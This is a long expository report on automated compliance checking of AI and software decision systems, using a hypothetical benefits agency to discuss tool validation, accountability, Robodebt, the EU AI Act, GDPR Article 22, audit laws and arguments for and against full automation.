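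The decision system is the third thing that can change. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained to identify dog breeds that could classify a cat as a particular breed, because nobody had taught it to check first whether the animal was a dog. A checking tool that also assumed every animal was a dog would confirm that the system had returned a valid breed. Ellul and colleagues, several of whom worked for Malta's technology regulator, point out that tests are only as good as the situations they cover. A system may also encounter new situations once it is in use, and one that keeps learning may start to behave differently.

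They therefore recommend runtime verification, which uses additional code to monitor a running system and intervene if it goes outside set limits. A scheduled audit may come too late. Ellul and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a financial firm that lost $460 million in less than an hour because of a fault in a trading program. If the number of decisions to stop payments suddenly doubled, the benefits agency could automatically put those decisions on hold and have someone investigate before the claimants lost money.

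The agency can monitor the check in a similar way. If 4 per cent of 100,000 monthly claims normally produce a flag, chance alone should rarely move the total by more than about 120 from 4,000. A fall to 3,700 would justify an investigation, though the cause might be better decisions. A steady total doesn't show that the check still works, because the check can keep producing 4,000 flags while raising more false alarms and missing more violations.

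Each check should therefore list the legal provisions, software version and data fields it depends on. If any of these change, the agency should retest the check before relying on it again. The check should also have an expiry date, because people may not notice a gradual change in who applies for benefits.

### Validating a checking tool

Before using a new check, the agency should test it on cases whose correct result it already knows. Marino and Lane propose such a test for whole AI systems. Researchers would save complete snapshots of systems, including their data, code, documents and logs. Some systems would comply with the law and others would violate various provisions. Experts would write the correct finding for each violation, and researchers would compare the tool's findings with the experts' findings. Marino and Lane acknowledge that experts may disagree about the correct finding.

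The agency could build a simpler set from old claims. Two reviewers would judge each claim separately, without seeing the check's result, and a legal officer would settle their disagreements. A random sample might contain no rare violations, so the agency could add some by copying lawful claims and introducing one error into each, such as a late notice or last year's income limit. As with the claims planted for reviewers, the set should include lawful claims that look suspicious.

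The number of cases limits what the test can show. If a check finds all 30 known examples of one kind of violation, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. With 300 examples and no misses, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. The agency should report these results separately for each kind of violation, because good results on late notices could hide poor ones on exempt income.

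The results counted as correct need checking too. Manrique and colleagues found an answer option in their own expert-reviewed question set that read "thirty percent (10%)". If every tool failed the same case, an auditor would have to examine the case before blaming the tools.

A test should also resemble the work that the tool will do. In the Colombian study, the best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to write answers, none scored above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly measures factual agreement with an expert's answer. Answers could lose marks for being incomplete as well as for being wrong, so the score is not the share of answers that were correct. In a smaller sample, however, only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct. Multiple-choice results predicted which models would write better answers, but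 were a poor guide to how reliable those answers were.

Buyers also have to check how a published score is defined. Marino and Lane's "precision", for example, is the share of passes that are correct. In the original example, the agency's checks passed 96,000 claims, including 200 violations. Their precision by this definition would be 99.8 per cent, even though they missed a fifth of all violations. Under the definition used here, it was 20 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, so the agency should ask for the number of cases in each category.

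Using several language models to mark a test requires similar care, because ten models' opinions about one claim are not ten independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using panels of 100 examples. In one group of panels, counting every model's vote separately produced a statistically significant difference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when counting each example once. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the errors that models share.

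After any change to the tool, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and look at every difference. Suppose the old version finds 900 of 1,000 known violations and the new one finds 910. The new version might find 50 that the old one missed but miss 40 that the old one found. If those 40 all concern disability payments, the agency may not want the update. Running both versions on live claims for a month before switching would reveal problems that the saved cases don't cover.

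Someone independent should also examine the validation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts two approaches from financial auditing. The auditor can test the system herself (direct assessment) or examine the evidence from the organisation's own tests (indirect verification). Either way, she needs criteria specific enough that she can clearly decide whether the evidence meets them.

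Lam and colleagues, who work for the AI audit firm BABL AI, prefer verification because it takes less work and keeps the auditor from judging the quality of her own tests. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. It would make sense for the benefits agency to combine the two. The auditor could examine the full validation report and run the check herself on a few dozen cases the supplier has never seen.

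This still leaves the question of who checks the auditor. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls this a "regress of mistrust". An audit moves the need for trust from the organisation to the auditor, who then needs an audit too. They propose publishing the criteria and at least some of the results, so that outsiders can judge the audit for themselves. The agency could do this without publishing the test cases.

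### Evidence from financial audit

Financial auditors already use software on a large scale. For instance, a program can compare every invoice in a company's accounts with the order, the delivery record and the payment, instead of examining a sample of sales. In June 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, adopted rules on such technology-assisted analysis. The rules apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025.

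The rules deal with several of the same problems. When a program picks out items that meet the auditor's criteria, she has to investigate them and consider whether they reveal an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. If she uses one analysis for two purposes, it has to achieve both. When the company gives her electronic information that it received from someone else, such as a bank, she must understand where it came from and how the company handled it. She must also either compare it with what the company originally received or test the controls that protect it from alteration. At the benefits agency, the comparison would be between the postal company's original file and the copy in the agency's database.

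It is less clear whether these tools make audits better. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published a review of how six of the largest audit firms approve automated tools. It found that the firms monitored how many teams used the tools, mostly to manage software licences, but did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. Widespread use by large firms is therefore weak evidence that the tools work, though the review doesn't show that they are ineffective.

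The benefits agency could measure the effect directly by planting known violations among some claims and randomly deciding which claims reviewers examine with the tool. If reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the violations without it and 80 per cent with it, the agency would need about 290 planted violations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should also compare how often reviewers mistake lawful decisions for violations with and without the tool.

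## Who answers for the result, and what the law requires

The benefits agency can use testing to find out whether a check, a reviewer or both missed a violation. Testing doesn't settle who has to answer for it. That depends on who was in charge of the judgement, who has to explain it and who is liable if it was wrong, and these are often different people.

Suppose the notice check correctly flags a claim, the reviewer dismisses the flag by mistake, and the claimant loses five days of payments. The reviewer was in charge of that finding, but the agency owes the claimant the money and has to explain the mistake, probably through someone who has never spoken to the reviewer. If a fault in the supplier's software delayed the notice, the agency may be able to recover its loss under the contract, but the claimant has no part in that dispute.

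Cobbe and colleagues use Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor must account for its conduct to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. The forum may be elected representatives, a court, an auditor or regulator, professional peers, or the public. One violation can therefore need several explanations. The claimant wants to know what happened to her money, while an auditor wants to know how many other claims had the same fault.

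Liability usually falls on the organisation that uses the system, as it did in Michigan. Claimants may find it hard to hold the supplier liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a wrongly stopped benefit. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

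### The record of one flagged claim

Whether a finding is traceable depends on what the agency records. Suppose the agency posted a notice on 12 May and stopped the payment on 21 May, nine days later. Its record of the claim might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claims software, version 4.2, stopped the payment on 21 May because recorded income was above the limit |
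| Rule | Fourteen days' notice, counted from posting; the legal officer approved this reading on 10 January |
| Check | Notice check, version 7, raised a flag at 02:10 on 22 May |
| Evidence | Letter log and scanned postmark, both dated 12 May |
| Review | Reviewer's name; she opened the file at 10:05 on 26 May, entered both dates before the draft finding appeared, and signed at 10:24 |
| Finding | Violation: the notice was five days short, and the claimant had not asked for the payment to stop |
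| Remedy | Five days' benefit, paid on 29 May |
| Explanation | Letter of 27 May with the finding, the reasons and how to challenge them |
| Challenge | None so far; an appeals officer can change the finding |

A colleague who had no part in the case should be able to check the finding from this record alone. The times matter because, in Michigan, the times in the log cast doubt on the state's claim that an examiner had made the fraud findings.

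Whether the claimant can contest the finding depends on what she disputes. If she says the postmark is wrong, the appeals officer can look at the envelope. If she says the agency misread her income, the notice finding is irrelevant, because the payment should never have stopped. The record then has to show the income figure and the document it came from, and someone needs the power to reopen the original decision.

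She might also argue that the fourteen days run from delivery. A reviewer cannot settle that for one claim, so the challenge has to go to the legal officer. If the claimant is right, version 7 has been passing unlawful decisions since January. The agency can use the version number in each record to find every decision that version passed, and it has to run the corrected check on all of them, because paying only the person who complained would leave everyone else's losses uncorrected.

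Cobbe and colleagues also recommend recording disclosures, including what the organisation released, to whom and in what form. They note that many organisations appear badly prepared to disclose what they must. The agency could test its own readiness by having a claimant request the record of her claim and timing the reply.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A record with the reviewer's name on it also makes her easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility often falls on a person who had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for the failure, and this protects the technology.

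One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the pipe fault that started the sequence and had kept the reactor running.

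In the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer discarded its readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

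Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

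Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often this happens, and she writes about perceived blame rather than legal liability. But perceptions of blame can affect legal outcomes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

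Elish explains that the rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The same problem could easily arise in compliance work. If the benefits agency's supplier writes into its contract that a qualified person must verify every result, a missed violation is always the agency's fault, and the agency has an obvious reviewer to blame.

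Green makes the same complaint about policies on government algorithms, which he thinks let agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. His proposal would put the burden on the people who choose the system. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, it would have to justify in writing why it should use one at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

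It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for what she could have done differently. She needs the authority to dismiss a flag, delay a remedy and question the check itself without first persuading a manager. She also needs to know what the record leaves out and where the check is weak. If the letter log records when letters were drafted and nobody told her, whoever runs the log is responsible for the resulting mistake.

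Time is the easiest of these to measure. If a manager tells the agency's five reviewers to clear all 4,000 flagged claims in a month, each reviewer has twelve minutes per claim instead of twenty. The manager should sign for that choice, and the record should include the quota, so that someone who later investigates a missed violation can see how long the reviewer had.

### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

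Even a reviewer with enough time and authority can't fix a check that applies the wrong law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the scheme divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and demanded repayment of the calculated overpayment.

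Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. Michigan made a similar mistake with quarterly wages.

Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described how officials came to rely on averages anyway. Lawyers at the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that reached the cabinet stated that none was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, and the department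 left that advice in draft. Tribunals ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view and the scheme continued. The government stopped using averages as sole evidence only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice had no legal basis.

By then, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021.

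An automatic check built on the same reading of the law would not have caught this. It would have divided the annual income by 26, found that the debt matched and passed it. Validation would not have helped if the officials who wrote the known answers also accepted averaging, because the check could then have scored 100 per cent for both precision and recall. Reviewers following the same manual would also have agreed with it.

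The benefits agency therefore needs a source of correct answers that does not depend on its own reading of the law, and appeals are the obvious one. Each time a tribunal overturns a decision that the check had passed, the agency should add the case to its test set and have a lawyer who did not write the rule decide whether other decisions are affected. It should also keep advice it disagrees with, including drafts, alongside the approved reading. In Australia, some of the people who knew about the legal problem could not stop the scheme, and others with the authority to stop it did not ask about the problem.

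The commission recommended giving people clear routes to challenge automated decisions. It also recommended making the underlying rules available to independent experts, who might have quickly spotted the problem with the averaging rule if they could have read it. Finally, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### The EU's AI law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on two parties. The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. For the claims software, these are the supplier and the agency. Four articles shape how they can divide checking between software and staff:

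| Article | What software may do | What people must do | Start date for new benefits systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | The supplier builds in logs that make operation traceable | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | Recommend or decide | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 26, deployers | Run within the supplier's instructions | The agency appoints competent overseers with authority and support, monitors the system, and keeps logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
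| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance | The supplier plans the monitoring and assesses continued compliance | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates. Without it, the first three articles would have applied from 2 August 2026. The December 2027 date covers systems that the law firm Cuatrecasas calls "stand-alone" in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These include systems that decide access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

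The Act applies to systems already in use before the new date only if someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and suppliers and public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030. If the agency's software uses AI and is already running, claimants may wait almost four more years for these protections.

Article 72 technically already applies, because it is not in any of the three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those was postponed, so the supplier probably has no practical duty until December 2027. The Omnibus also dropped a compulsory template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

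The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. It requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since teaching students about the bias only partly reduced their errors in Skitka's experiment.

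Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. A system that stops payments by itself can comply if people can oversee it effectively. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

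Logs that satisfy Article 12 could also leave out much of the record of the flagged claim. The article covers events in the system, so the logs might contain the flag and the software version but not the reviewer's reasons. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs. A claimant who learns of an error in the seventh month could find them gone, unless another law requires the agency to keep them longer.

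The agency has to ask separately whether the Act covers its checking tool. A program that only compares two dates is probably not AI under the Act, which is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A language model that grades refusal letters is AI. It might fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but that exemption does not cover tools that profile people. Scoring claimants by their likely income or behaviour would probably count as profiling, while comparing a letter with a rule might not.

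To find out whether software refuses one group more often, the agency has to know who belongs to that group, and data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July 2026. It allows deployers to process this information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The agency must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the information once it has corrected the bias. Other parties must not have access to the information, which could prevent an outside auditor from running the test.

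The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Another change helps an agency that turns a general product into a high-risk system. Such an agency takes over the provider's duties, but the original supplier must give it technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

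### Decisions by software alone

Data protection law sets the stronger limit on substitutive automation in Europe. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need a law authorising its automated decisions.

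Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people are involved somewhere in every machine decision, so the dispute is about when they are involved. At the benefits agency, a legal officer approves the rule months before a claim arrives, and an appeals officer may look at the claim months afterwards. Neither takes part in the decision, so it still counts as solely automated under Article 22.

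The EU's Court of Justice made this harder to avoid in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a decisive credit score can itself count as a decision. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the credit agency, which could, would say that it had decided nothing. If the benefits agency's staff stopped payments whenever a risk tool recommended it, the tool's score could likewise count as the decision.

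A 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see. A benefits claimant could similarly be told that her recorded income was €40 above the limit, which she could check against her payslip.

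National courts have looked at what the human did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. The agency's review times and rates of disagreement would be useful evidence for either side in such a case.

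In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far it relies on profiling. An organisation may let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided that it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim would get more protection than one based only on income. Ministers can make regulations on what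 counts as meaningful involvement.

American law has no general equivalent, but Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court on the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges may consider a score, but it cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

### Laws that require audits

The AI Act requires human oversight of benefits software but does not require an outsider to check that oversight. The supplier assesses its own compliance before selling the software. Independent assessment bodies mainly deal with biometric systems and with AI in products that already need outside approval.

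New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain hiring software, called automated employment decision tools, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The software may rank and reject applicants without human review. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool.

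Employers mostly decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, counts more than any other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters consider each score alongside other material may therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Article 22 creates a similar incentive to add a human reviewer. In both cases, adding a reviewer can remove a legal safeguard even if the reviewer doesn't change any decisions.

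Compliance with Local Law 144 appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Because employers can decide that the law does not apply to them, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's consumer protection department enforces the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's helpline misrouted 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

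Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of violation. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the software treated other people and may not even know the employer used it. The city would probably find more violations by choosing employers at random, including those that have published nothing, and asking how they use scores.

The effect of an audit requirement also depends on who counts as an auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025 that did not become law in that year's session, would have a state agency enrol AI auditors, publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. The bill leaves the choice of audit methods largely to the auditors. Clients could use the register to find out whether anyone had complained about an auditor, but not whether the auditor's tests would catch a wrongly stopped payment.

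## Whether people should remain in the process

The law often requires a person somewhere in the process, but that doesn't settle whether people should be there. Some researchers want software to make compliance judgements by itself, because people are slow, expensive and often wrong. Others think a person has to make some of these judgements, or at least answer for them, even if software would get more of them right.

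### The argument from speed

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane argue that full automation of AI compliance is inevitable. They say AI systems are becoming too large for people to assess and change too fast for an assessment to stay correct, and that a human step delays repairs. Their argument also assumes that software can judge compliance reliably, since speeding up an unreliable process would only produce mistakes sooner.

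The point about size is partly right. AI systems often combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and may soon include hundreds of agents. Even their developers can struggle to understand them. This is a good reason to let software collect and test the evidence, but a weaker reason to let it decide what the evidence means, because a report of three defects can be short even if the system is enormous. Reports aren't always short, though, and METR's investigators could not read everything a model wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

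Many developers update their systems continuously. If an assessment takes two and a half days and the system changes every day, the assessment always describes an old version. But most changes don't affect compliance with most rules. At the benefits agency, a new screen layout cannot change the date a notice went out. The agency has to repeat an assessment only when something that assessment depends on has changed.

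Delay can do harm. Suppose a software update makes the agency stop 100 payments a day without notice. If a person takes three days to approve the repair, 300 more claimants lose money. The agency could avoid most of this by automatically putting those decisions on hold, as suggested earlier, until a person has chosen the repair. Marino and Lane's design includes a pause, but only for when automatic repairs keep failing. During a pause, the agency would keep paying some people who are no longer entitled. Pausing would also be a poor solution for software that dispatches ambulances.

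The assumption that software can judge compliance is the weakest part of the argument. Marino and Lane expect automation to improve compliance by removing human error. This requires a correct answer that software can compute and researchers can measure. They acknowledge that some people consider compliance "not binary", and that real grey areas would threaten the value and viability of their programme. They also note that researchers have no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias, so compliance with some provisions may be hard to measure by any method.

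There are probably real grey areas in the law, although one of the three lawyers who disagreed sharply about the benchmark's credit-scoring system may have made a mistake. If competent lawyers still disagree after discussing the facts, a program's "compliant" result reflects only one side of a legal dispute.

Automatic repair also involves choices about values. A repair might make a model less biased but also less accurate. In Marino and Lane's design, the software might abandon such a repair if accuracy drops by more than a limit set by the developer. The developer has then decided in advance how much accuracy to give up to comply, a choice the law may not leave to developers.

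### How far costs could fall

Cost is the other main argument for automation. Ohm (2025), a law professor, predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will soon make compliance so cheap that lawmakers can ignore its cost for most regulations. He argues that most compliance work is a simpler kind of legal work that involves reading rules, summarising documents and writing reports, which language models already do well. He goes through the EU's AI Act and concludes that software can partly or entirely automate every burdensome obligation in it.

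Ohm's prediction covers only the work of showing and organising compliance, and leaves out the cost of changing what an organisation does. If a new law required the benefits agency to give 28 days' notice instead of 14, he would count the hours that staff spent reading the law, rewriting the check and reporting the results, but not the extra two weeks of benefit that the agency had to pay.

Partly automated compliance can still involve a lot of human work. Ohm expects cybersecurity to need human experts for now. He accepts that software cannot fully automate a duty to consult the public or to have a board scrutinise a decision, and that badly drafted rules will also be hard to automate. A legislature that wants people to stay involved can therefore require it, though complying with that rule will always cost something.

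O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect a smaller fall. They think AI agents could test other AI systems, file reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. But agents cannot guard a data centre, and some safety tests need people to try to make a model misbehave. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the wait would cost as much as before, because software can't shorten it.

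The possible savings depend heavily on the industry. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. Even if software took over all of those tasks, the average firm could save at most that share of its labour costs. Banks could save much more, since financial crime compliance costs an estimated $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada.

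Marino and Lane cite estimates that put the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost, and at as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The €7,500 estimate mentioned earlier was for assessing a system. If most of the money goes on making systems comply, rather than on assessing them, cheaper assessments will save little of it.

Some people doubt that AI can do this work. Ohm replies that if AI is too unreliable even for routine compliance, governments have a stronger reason to regulate the companies that make it. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it doesn't help an organisation that has already replaced its reviewers with an unreliable tool.

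He also warns that cheap compliance could tempt lawmakers to write rules too complex for people to understand. If only software could follow the rules, a reviewer could still sign the finding, but she wouldn't be in charge of it because she couldn't tell whether the software had applied the rules correctly.

### Laws that wait for the software

If compliance is going to become cheaper, lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate before it does. They could pass a law now and hope that costs fall, as the expected cost of the US Clean Power Plan did, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, consider this approach risky. They suggest "automatability triggers", which would bring a law into force only once software could do much of the compliance work.

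One example is a law that would fine anyone who exported certain AI models' weights without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and could substantially help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. "Substantially" means raising the person's chance of success by 50 per cent, or halving the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Testing whether a model can give that much help currently takes a lot of expert work, which a small company might not be able to afford.

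The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce reasonably determined that an automated system met these conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- Its false positive rate is at most 1 per cent, and so is its false negative rate.
- It is available to every firm subject to the law on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, at no more than $10,000 per evaluation.
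- It produces an easily interpretable summary of its analysis for a person to review.

O'Keefe and Frazier's numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the human review matters. If firms tested 1,000 models and the law covered one, the tool would almost certainly identify it, but would also wrongly report about ten others as covered. About nine in ten of its positive results would be wrong. If the law covered 100 of the models, the tool would report about 108, and only nine of those results would be wrong. The $10 million threshold should exclude many harmless models, but nobody knows what share of the rest could help someone make a pathogen.

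Each false positive could stop a firm from releasing a harmless model, but people would have to examine only about 11 positive results instead of evaluating all 1,000 models by hand. For those 11 models, the arrangement is supportive as long as the reviewer can overrule the tool. Testing all 1,000 models would cost up to $10 million, which is cheap for each firm but expensive per dangerous model found.

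It would be hard to establish that the tool met the 1 per cent limit for misses. To be 95 per cent confident that it did, the Secretary would need to test it on about 300 models known to be covered and find no misses. There may not be 300 such models in the world, and building them for the test would be dangerous. The tool would also be dangerous if misused. O'Keefe and Frazier note that someone could use its results to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

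Current proposals often apply only to models that took a lot of computing power to train, so the cost of compliance falls mostly on wealthy companies. A trigger that delayed the law until tools could automate compliance would limit the cost for every firm. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect it to encourage companies to develop these tools, because the law would create a market for them once it took effect. But the AI companies best able to build the tools might be the ones the law would restrict, and they could postpone the law by not building them.

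Dangerous models might also arrive before the tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, and say that whether a trigger is desirable depends on how policymakers weigh regulating too late against regulating too early. A law about pathogens would be safer with a fixed date on which it takes effect even if no tool is ready.

### Legal benefits for using approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that if regulators can identify tools that work, the law could reward firms for using them. A regulator might inspect those firms less often or less thoroughly. In an enforcement case, a court might presume that a firm complied while it was using the tool, unless the regulator proved otherwise. The strongest reward would be to treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence claims.

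These benefits differ greatly in how they affect anyone the tool fails to protect. Suppose an approved tool misses a fault in a product and the fault injures someone. With fewer inspections, the regulator is less likely to discover the fault. A presumption of compliance would make it harder for the regulator to win, but new evidence could still overturn the presumption. Conclusive evidence of care would defeat the injured person's negligence claim even if she could prove that the tool was wrong.

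O'Keefe and Frazier propose several safeguards. A firm would have to use the tool properly, and would lose its protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. The tools should resist manipulation. Regulators would have to be confident that the tools achieved the intended safety results in practice, not just in tests. Regulators should also keep the market competitive, perhaps by waiting until several suppliers had suitable tools.

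Those conditions would still leave people with a lot to check. The tool cannot report what a firm left out, so someone has to compare the tool's inputs with the firm's other records. Competition should keep prices down, but firms might choose whichever approved tool was most likely to pass them. The regulator would therefore have to keep comparing the tools on cases with known answers.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) would make automated systems, instead of their users, liable for compliance errors. For example, TurboTax, the American tax software, would be liable for mistakes in its customers' returns. Enforcing the law against one program would be more efficient than pursuing each user, because the program makes decisions for many people. A program has no money, so in practice its supplier would have to pay.

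Suppliers may try to use their contracts to avoid liability for their tools' mistakes. Pasquale describes the terms of DoNotPay, a chatbot that helped people contest parking tickets. The company accepted no liability for errors and required users to cover its losses if their use of the service led to a claim against it. If the law protected firms that used an approved tool and the supplier's contract protected the supplier, the people harmed by the tool's mistakes would bear the loss. A law that protects the firm should therefore make the supplier liable, which would also give the supplier a reason to look for errors.

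### The judgement inside the software

The argument for keeping people in the process starts from the human judgements already built into compliance software. In 2010, after the global financial crisis, the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argued that programmers who build this software choose how to interpret the law, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. The managers who use the software may not fully understand those choices.

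Regulators sometimes write broad principles because they want firms to use their judgement, but software can turn those principles into fixed rules. For example, a regulator might require a bank to hold enough capital for the risks it takes. The bank's software might calculate this from its losses over the past two years. If those years were calm, the software would report that the bank needed little capital, even if its managers knew that house prices were about to fall. The bank would then pass its own check while holding too little capital for its risks. Bamberger concluded that software for managing risk could itself create risk.

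Bamberger's other objection was that "private third-parties invisible to regulators" should not be deciding what the law means. Legislators and regulators make rules through a public process, but programmers interpret them in private.

A supporter of automation could reply that human interpretation is often just as private. A reviewer may apply her own reading of "undue delay" for years without writing it down, while a colleague applies a different one. An auditor can at least run a program on test cases to find out what it does. This reply is strong if the organisation lets someone inspect the program. Bamberger's remedies, none of which requires a person to decide every case, were more transparency, better technical expertise among regulators, and cooperation between regulators and firms that recognised the importance of human judgement.

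Pasquale doubts that software can extract the requirements from a law. He examines a project at Carnegie Mellon University that translated American health privacy rules into a form that computers could process. One rule requires a health care provider to post a notice for people to read. The researchers divided this rule into a subject (the provider), an action (post), an object (the notice) and a purpose (for people to read it).

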